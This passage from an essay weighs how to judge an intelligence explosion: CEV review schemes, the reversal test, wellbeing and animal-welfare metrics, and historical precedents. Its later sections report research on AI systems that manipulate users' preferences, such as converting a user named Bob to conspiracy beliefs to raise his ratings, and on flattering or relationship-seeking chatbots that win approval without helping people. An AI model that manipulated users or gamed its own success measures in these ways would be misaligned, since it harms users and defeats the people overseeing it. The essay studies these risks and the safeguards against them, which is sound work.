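People could ask the AI to predict what it would bring about and then look at the prediction, instead of calculating averages. Arbital's entry on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) explains why this is harder than it sounds.

Looking at a predicted future lets the builders of a superintelligence catch mistakes, but it also tempts them to "correct" anything they dislike. Suppose the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and told it to follow CEV. If they had looked at the predicted future, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and changed the program until it produced some. But a programming error might have turned their world into paperclips if they had refused on principle to look.

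The proposed compromise is a single reviewer who sees the prediction and may answer only "proceed" or "stop". The programmers learn nothing else about a plan that the reviewer rejects. To prevent leaks, the entry suggests that the reviewer be a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". This would give the volunteer a strong reason to approve a doubtful plan.

A reviewer who can only say no can't design the future, but can still steer it by refusing repeatedly. If the programmers keep producing new versions, a reviewer who wants the glorious deaths can reject each one until a version happens to include them. Repeated attempts are a bad sign even with an honest reviewer, because the version that passes may have flaws that nobody noticed.

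Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer approves every sound plan and catches 90% of flawed ones. If 90% of the programmers' plans are sound, about 99% of approved plans are sound. But if only 10% are sound, about 53% of approved plans are sound and nearly half are flawed. Inspection therefore works well only as a last check on a method that people already have good reason to trust.

The reviewer must also understand the prediction. A summary of a future that lasts millions of years has to leave out most of it, so whoever writes the summary can decide what the reviewer notices. According to the entry, a detailed prediction could also contain material that manipulates the reviewer.

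### A check against a selfish majority

The method could also work perfectly and still produce a terrible result, for example if 90% of people still wanted to own artificial people after long reflection. In this example, the majority never helped the project, so the project's supporters would owe them nothing in return. The supporters would also have no reason to treat the majority's judgement as wiser than their own.

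The safeguard that Arbital's entry proposes, with its repeated extrapolation and contributors' veto, works in three stages:

1. The AI works out what everyone alive would want on reflection. It then works out what the project's contributors would want on reflection, weighted by how much each contributed, and finds out whether they would accept the first result.
2. If they wouldn't, the AI repeats the first step without the parts of people that have no concern for others. The contributors' reflective selves vote again.
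3. If they reject this result too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

Like the single reviewer, the contributors can only accept or reject. The AI must also ignore any hope they have of getting something better at the next stage, so that they reject a result only if it is too horrible to allow. It must also remove everyone else's worries about the vote, because otherwise people's extrapolated wishes might change just to get past the check.

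This cleverly limits temptation, and the Greeks' reflective selves might no longer miss the glorious deaths. But the same process produces both these reflective selves and the plan. If the AI misunderstands what it means to "know more", the mistake will affect both the plan and the vote on it, and may be why they agree. A living reviewer avoids this problem but has the prejudices of their time. It would make sense to use both, with the living reviewer looking only for gross failures, such as a world with nobody in it.

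Weighting votes by contribution is harder to defend. It could give a billionaire who paid for the project a larger say than all of its engineers, and people who contributed nothing would have no vote on whether the result was too horrible.

### The reversal test

Reviewers and voters may also reject a good future just because it is unfamiliar. This status quo bias explained some of the refusals to enter the experience machine. The veil-of-ignorance experiments tried to reduce the influence of self-interest, while *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a way to detect status quo bias.

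A survey offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, about 60% chose the service they already had, and only 6% chose the cheaper service with frequent cuts. Among customers who already had that cheaper service, 58% chose to keep it and 6% chose the reliable one. It would be surprising if both groups had happened to start with the service that suited them best.

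The reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks increasing it would be bad, the test is to ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they must believe the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few levels can be like that, so they should explain why ours is one of them.

For example, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried in its report *Beyond Therapy* that much longer lives might lose some of their worth. It also said it wouldn't want lives to be shorter than they are now, although American life expectancy had risen by 30 years in a century. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council needs to give a reason for thinking the present maximum lifespan is about right.

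People who fear that greater intelligence would make everyone bored or more competitive face the question of whether lower intelligence would be better. Hardly any of them would put lead in the water supply to make people less intelligent.

There are several possible answers to the test:

- Evolution may have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. This is less convincing for intelligence, because our ancestors didn't need to read and couldn't spare the food for a larger brain.
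- Changing may cost more than it is worth. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would mean replacing clothes, cars and doorways.
- The change may be too risky, if the possible losses are larger than the possible gains.
- The change may turn people into different people, so that those who exist now don't benefit.

Bostrom and Ord add a second test to deal with these answers. In it, a poison enters the water and slightly damages everybody's brain. Doctors have a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by as much as the poison lowers it, so people take it and stay as they were. Years later, the poison begins to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they are today unless somebody intervenes. Almost nobody would agree to put the poison back. But then it is hard to see why the treatment would have bad results if there had never been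 any poison.

The same thought experiment works for lifespan. Suppose pollution shortens lives, and people take a drug that slows ageing to make up for it. If the air later clears, the drug would let them live longer than their grandparents did, and few would take up heavy smoking to prevent that.

### Where the reversal test fails

The test works best for small changes. The best length of life could easily lie somewhere between 80 and 1,400 years, so a person can want to live to 120 and refuse to live to 1,400 without showing any bias. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test's verdict is less definite when the change is large. An intelligence explosion would bring many very large changes at once.

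The reversal test also works badly for equality. If an average person becomes richer or poorer than everyone else, society becomes less equal, so that person's present level of wealth is the best one by that standard. The test mostly leaves out questions about rights and consent, because it covers only whether the consequences would be good. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer cases than its inventors believed, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to meet its challenge.

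Passing the test doesn't make an intelligence explosion a good idea. Someone may agree that longer lives and greater intelligence would be improvements, and still oppose a launch because of a 10% risk that it kills everyone.

The test also applies to the pace of AI development. People who oppose slowing it down should consider whether they would like to speed it up, and vice versa. Anyone who rejects both has to explain why competition between a few companies happens to have produced the best possible pace.

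## How would anyone know afterwards whether lives had improved?

People could say that lives had improved after an intelligence explosion only if somebody had measured how well they were going in the same way before and after it. Researchers already have several such measures, and an intelligence explosion could raise one while lowering another.

### Asking people about their lives

The best-known method is a single survey question. The polling company Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder where 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 is the worst. It usually questions about 1,000 people per country each year. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, ranks countries by their three-year average. Finland came first for 2023–2025 with 7.76 and Afghanistan last with 1.45. Scores had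 risen significantly since 2006–2010 in 79 of 136 countries and fallen in 41.

Each person decides what matters when rating their life on the ladder, but the rating is a poor measure of how their days feel. Gallup also asks whether people recently felt worried, sad or angry. Helliwell and colleagues found that these feelings had become more common in every region of the world, including Central and Eastern Europe, which has most of the countries with the largest gains on the ladder.

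Researchers can measure feelings without relying on memory by contacting people several times a day and asking how they feel at that moment. In the 1990s, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The pain patients remembered afterwards depended mostly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure took. Repeated reports do reflect duration, but they record only feelings, so people in an experience machine would score very well.

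Bostrom's quality weights come from health economics, where a QALY is a year of life weighted by its quality. A year in full health has a weight of 1, and being dead has a weight of 0. To find the weights in between, researchers can ask people to trade time for health. If someone thinks ten years with severe back pain are as good as seven healthy years, a year with that pain has a weight of 0.7. A treatment that raised the weight to 0.9 for 20 years would produce 0.2 × 20 = 4 QALYs. People who have never had an illness often judge it to be worse than patients do, so the weights depend on whom researchers ask. Most QALY questionnaires also ignore friendship and freedom except where poor health limits them. Because the weight can't exceed 1, QALYs couldn't show that a superintelligence had made every year twice as good as a healthy year is now.

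A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person, for one year. Raising a thousand people from 6 to 7 for five years produces 5,000 WELLBYs. The British Treasury values one at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, which lets officials compare a park with a bus route. The method assumes that a rise from 2 to 3 is worth as much as a rise from 8 to 9. WELLBYs can also count extra years of life, but the result then depends on which score marks a life that is neither good nor bad. Forty extra years at 7 are worth 280 WELLBYs if that score is 0, and 200 if it is 2.

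Other surveys ask about several parts of life. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries, with plans to survey the same people every year for five years. Its main index averages twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. If an intelligence explosion made people healthier and richer but took away their sense of purpose, the separate answers would show it. The overall score might hide it, because all six areas count equally and gains in some can offset losses in others. None of the twelve questions is about political freedom, so losing the right to vote would not directly change the index.

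### Comparing answers from different cultures

Some countries do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Country | Ladder, 2023–2025 | Flourishing index, mostly 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.26 | 7.10 |
| United States | 6.82 | 7.11 |
| Japan | 6.13 | 5.89 |
| Indonesia | 5.62 | 8.10 |
| Tanzania | 3.90 | 7.19 |

Indonesia has the highest flourishing score of the 22 countries and Japan the lowest, although Japan scores higher on the ladder. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, also ranks Indonesia much higher for flourishing (tenth) than on the ladder (89th).

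Part of the explanation may be that a ladder makes people think of wealth and status. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* found that answers to a plain question about satisfaction match people's answers about flourishing more closely. The flourishing questions also have a weakness. They ask how far people agree that they always act to promote good, and people in some cultures agree with such statements more readily. People in some cultures also choose a lower level of happiness as their ideal, so a score of 7 from them may mean they are already close to it.

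Cultures' ideas of a good life may still overlap. In *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health*, people in several countries ranked signs of flourishing. Only one sign, having people around who really care about you, differed significantly in rank between countries. Singaporeans placed it higher than Britons or Malaysians did. With fewer than 400 participants, though, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

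The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues found a partial remedy. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, and then asked them to rate some invented characters on the same scale. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but they also rated the characters higher. Once the researchers corrected for this, the Mexican respondents had the higher ratings.

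The same method could help with comparisons over time. Suppose people in 2026 give an average of 7 to a written description of an ordinary life in 2026, and people in 2060 give it a 3. Standards have risen, so someone who rates their own life at 7 in 2060 is probably much better off than someone who did so in 2026. Their ratings of their own lives alone would show no change.

### Measuring how animals are doing

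Animals can't answer surveys, but researchers can see what they choose and how hard they will work for it. Hens push open heavy doors to reach a nest before they lay. In an experiment published in 2000, T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered chickens a choice between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds chose more of the drugged feed than healthy ones did, and the lamest chose the most. This is good evidence that lameness hurts them, although animals, like people, can also want things that harm them.

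Physiology is harder to interpret. Stress hormones rise when an animal is frightened, but also when it mates or plays. Low levels don't prove that an animal is content, because long-term stress can blunt the response.

A third method estimates how long animals spend in pain. The Welfare Footprint Project, a research group, sorts pain into four levels: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. Researchers estimate how many animals have a problem, how painful it is and how long the pain lasts. If 30% of shrimp have a disease that causes ten hours of disabling pain, the average shrimp spends three hours in disabling pain because of it. Rethink Priorities' *Quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* did this for 18 problems on shrimp farms. The method makes farms easy to compare, but it leaves out pleasure. To combine the four levels into one number, someone must also decide how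 many hours of annoying pain are as bad as an hour of excruciating pain.

Comparing animals with people requires an estimate of how much each species can feel. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* covers 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst an animal can feel, as a share of the same difference for a human. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, the researchers looked for evidence of 90 traits and estimated the welfare range at about 52% for pigs and 33% for chickens.

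These figures are very uncertain. The 90% range for chickens is about 0.2% to 87%. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives chickens an 88% chance of being able to feel at all and bees a 47% chance, with a range of 4% to 91% for bees. Rethink Priorities also reports that scientists know least about many of the traits related to emotion, which matter most here.

Critics object that the number of traits an animal has may have little to do with how strongly it feels. They also dispute the assumption that only pleasure and pain matter to a life, an assumption that lowers the value of anything people have and chickens lack. Counting brain cells instead would put a chicken at about 0.25% of a human (220 million against 86 billion), though nobody has shown that more cells mean stronger pain. Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders and offers them because people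 have to make decisions long before better research exists. This defence is fair because people who refuse to choose a number usually end up giving animals a weight of zero.

### One explosion, three verdicts

Suppose an intelligence explosion transforms a country of 100 million people and 400 million hens. Each life has a score, where 10 is the best life possible for its species in 2026, 0 is neither good nor bad, and a negative score is worse than no life.

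| Group | Size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| City workers | 60 million | 6 | 8 |
| Farm labourers | 30 million | 3 | 6 |
| Fishing families | 10 million | 7 | 5 |
| All people | 100 million | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Hens | 400 million | −3 | −5 |

Three tests give different verdicts:

| Test | People only | People and hens |
|---|---|---|
| Is the average higher? | Yes | Depends on how much hens count |
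| Is the worst-off group better off than the worst-off group before? | Yes (5 against 3) | No (−5 against −3) |
| Is every group better off? | No, fishing families lose | No, fishing families and hens lose |

The human average does not show the fishing families' loss, just as it did not show the loss in the unequal boom. The change also passes the worst-off test for people, because the fishing families are now the worst off but still better off than the labourers used to be. Only the group-by-group test detects the families' loss.

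People gain 190 million points in total (1.9 × 100 million). If a hen's welfare range is 33% of a human's, the hens lose 264 million (2 × 0.33 × 400 million), so the average for people and hens together falls. If the range is 0.25%, the hens lose only 2 million and the average rises. The gain and loss are equal at about 24%, which is well inside the range of uncertainty for chickens. We therefore can't tell from the average whether lives improved overall, but the change fails the other two tests as long as hens count at all.

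The group-by-group test also has a weakness, because its result depends on how someone chooses the groups. If the fishing families and the farm labourers were counted as one rural group, its average would rise from 4 to 5.75 and every human group would pass. A government that wanted good news could choose the groups after seeing the results, so somebody should publish the groups beforehand.

### What farming and industry did

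Two earlier changes in technology show how these tests work on real events. We have no record of how satisfied the first farmers were, but their bones hold some evidence of their health. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights that their DNA predicted. The early farmers were nearly four centimetres shorter than predicted, which suggests worse food or more disease in childhood. Heights recovered over the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages, but this was thousands of years too late to help the early farmers.

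Skeletons can be a misleading guide to whether past lives improved. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, archaeologists found more signs of hunger and infection after people turned to growing maize, and estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19. But James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that disease marks bone only if the person survives for a while, so an unmarked skeleton may belong to somebody who died quickly. A growing population also has a larger share of children, and therefore of child graves, which can lower the estimated life expectancy even if nobody's risk of dying has risen.

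If the usual reading of the evidence is right, farming did not improve the average life for a very long time. It did much better when judged by total wellbeing, since the world's population grew from a few million to a few hundred million by about 2,000 years ago.

Industrialisation left better records. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. In the large cities outside London, Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney put life expectancy at about 35 years in the 1820s and 29 in the 1830s. Heights suggest that health also worsened in the United States, where men born around 1890 were about four centimetres shorter than men born around 1830. But much of the height data comes from soldiers, and Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argue that taller men may have stopped enlisting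 as better jobs appeared, which would make the population look shorter than it was.

After 1840 British wages grew faster than output, and life expectancy has since doubled from about 40 years to about 80. Someone assessing in 1840 whether British lives had improved would therefore have reached a much worse verdict than someone assessing in 2000. Workers who died in the 1830s never saw these gains. Enslaved people in the United States lost far more than wages. They picked most of the cotton used in British mills, and their number rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860.

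Industrialisation has not yet improved the lives of farmed animals. At eight weeks, chickens of a breed sold in 2005 weigh more than four times as much as chickens of a 1957 breed given the same feed, and this growth often causes leg and heart problems. People killed about 6.6 billion chickens for meat in 1961 and now kill more than 70 billion a year. There are exceptions, such as the European Union's ban on the barest cages for hens since 2012, but after more than two centuries industrialisation still fails a group-by-group test that includes chickens.

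The bad period of an intelligence explosion might last a few years instead of the sixty it lasted in Britain. It might also be permanent, because Britain's recovery depended partly on workers who could strike and later vote, and people might lose that kind of power.

### When a machine can change the answers

All these measures assume that people's answers reflect how their lives are going, but answers can be inaccurate even without a superintelligence. In 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, a survey asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half the widowers said it was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the widows weren't healthier, and that people who have always gone without may stop seeing deprivation as a problem. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that people have lowered to match what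 is available.

People can adapt to a loss in good ways, as when someone who loses the use of their legs comes to love chess. A useful test is whether people would return to their old wishes if they had the old options back and knew about them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related point about training AI on people's moral judgements, which can change from one session to the next. Whether the later judgements should count more depends on why they changed, such as whether people had thought harder about the information in front of them.

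An AI could also cause the change itself, which is why Hibbard's later design relied on people's opinions from before the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and would score each round at −100. The first round turns him into a believer, and he would then score each round at 100. The result of ten rounds depends on which Bob does the scoring:

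| Whose opinion counts | Total for ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + (9 × 100) = 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 |

A system that tries to satisfy the preferences Bob has in each round therefore has an incentive to convert him. Relying on his first opinion seems safer, but it would keep him a believer if he had started as one. The table would be the same if the system were showing Bob history lessons that cured him of a prejudice, so the numbers alone can't show which of his opinions should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing whose opinion counts. Each either rewarded influence that people may not want or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many situations.

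Milder versions of this already happen. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average, so a company that judged its AI by users' ratings would have counted them as successes. Some users later regretted sending messages that the AI had written for them.

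### What trials of chatbots have found

Randomised trials can separate what people like from what helps them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials. In the larger one, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one.

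In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, people grew more attached to these versions and more interested in having AI companions in future. About 23% of all participants showed signs of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health, but they had made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AIs are conscious. An AI can therefore influence people's opinions about which beings matter morally, as well as their reports of how they feel.

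People's choice of a product doesn't prove that it helps them either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with one of three AIs or using none. Those with a flattering AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people. Yet when 500 others tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

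Whether lives seem to have improved also depends on what they are compared with. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice, but after two to three weeks they were no better off than people who had chatted with it about hobbies. Since both groups talked to an AI, the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than not doing so. A trial with 296 new students, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), compared a supportive chatbot with writing a daily sentence in a journal and with texting another student. The chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did, but it reduced loneliness no more than the journal.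 Texting another student did reduce loneliness.

Some AI products do help. In a six-week trial of an app built to help its users, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that their sense of belonging and closeness to their university improved, while the comparison group's stayed about the same. So an AI's intended purpose seems to matter a lot. These trials were short, and most of the effects were small. They provide little evidence about how people would live with a superintelligence, but they do show that even much weaker systems can win people's approval without improving their lives.

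### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to choose the questions, the groups and the dates before the explosion, and to store the answers where the AI can't alter them. The invented characters and descriptions of ordinary lives should go in the same archive. However, nobody in 2026 can be sure they have asked about everything that will matter, and some questions will make little sense to an uploaded mind.

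People other than the AI and its owners should do the measuring. They could compare what people report with things that are harder to fake, such as death rates, children's growth and how many people move away. This would catch false statistics, but not an AI that had changed people's feelings, because an honest surveyor would simply record the altered answers. Surveyors who need the AI's help to understand the world might not stay independent for long.

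A limit on influence deals with that problem more directly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how a person's preferences develop with the AI to how they would have developed without it, then capping both the total difference and how fast it grows. But nobody can observe the life the person would have had without the AI. A cap would also slow good changes, such as losing a prejudice.

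Giving people a real chance to leave provides evidence that a survey can't, particularly if they spend some time away before deciding. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became less lonely and saw more people in person, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants had used AI mainly to get things done rather than for company, and may never have noticed this effect without being asked to stop.

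The trial also shows how hard it is to study exit. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* reports that only 500 people completed the final survey and that more dropped out of the one-day group, which could have skewed the result. The two-week group showed no detectable change in general wellbeing. After an intelligence explosion, leaving could be far harder than blocking a few websites. Being allowed to leave doesn't make someone free to go if their job, medicine and friends all depend on the AI. And as in Nozick's framework, a right to leave doesn't protect people if the AI can alter them so that they want to stay.

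Comparison groups would help to separate the AI's effects from everything else that changed. A lottery could create them. If a new way of life became available to a tenth of willing towns each year, in random order, researchers could compare the towns that had it with those still waiting. This would be a better comparison than one with communities that refuse new technology, which differed from everyone else to begin with. But waiting for a cure can kill people, and few would accept a ten-year queue for one. The method also fails for anything that affects everybody at once, such as a change of government or a war, because no unaffected group is left to compare with.

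Hens can't join a lottery or describe their lives, but they can choose where to live. Inspectors could connect two kinds of barn with a door and count how many hens settle in each. Breeders might undermine this test by producing hens that don't mind the worse barn. That change might improve the hens' lives, or it might only stop them from showing that the barn is bad for them.
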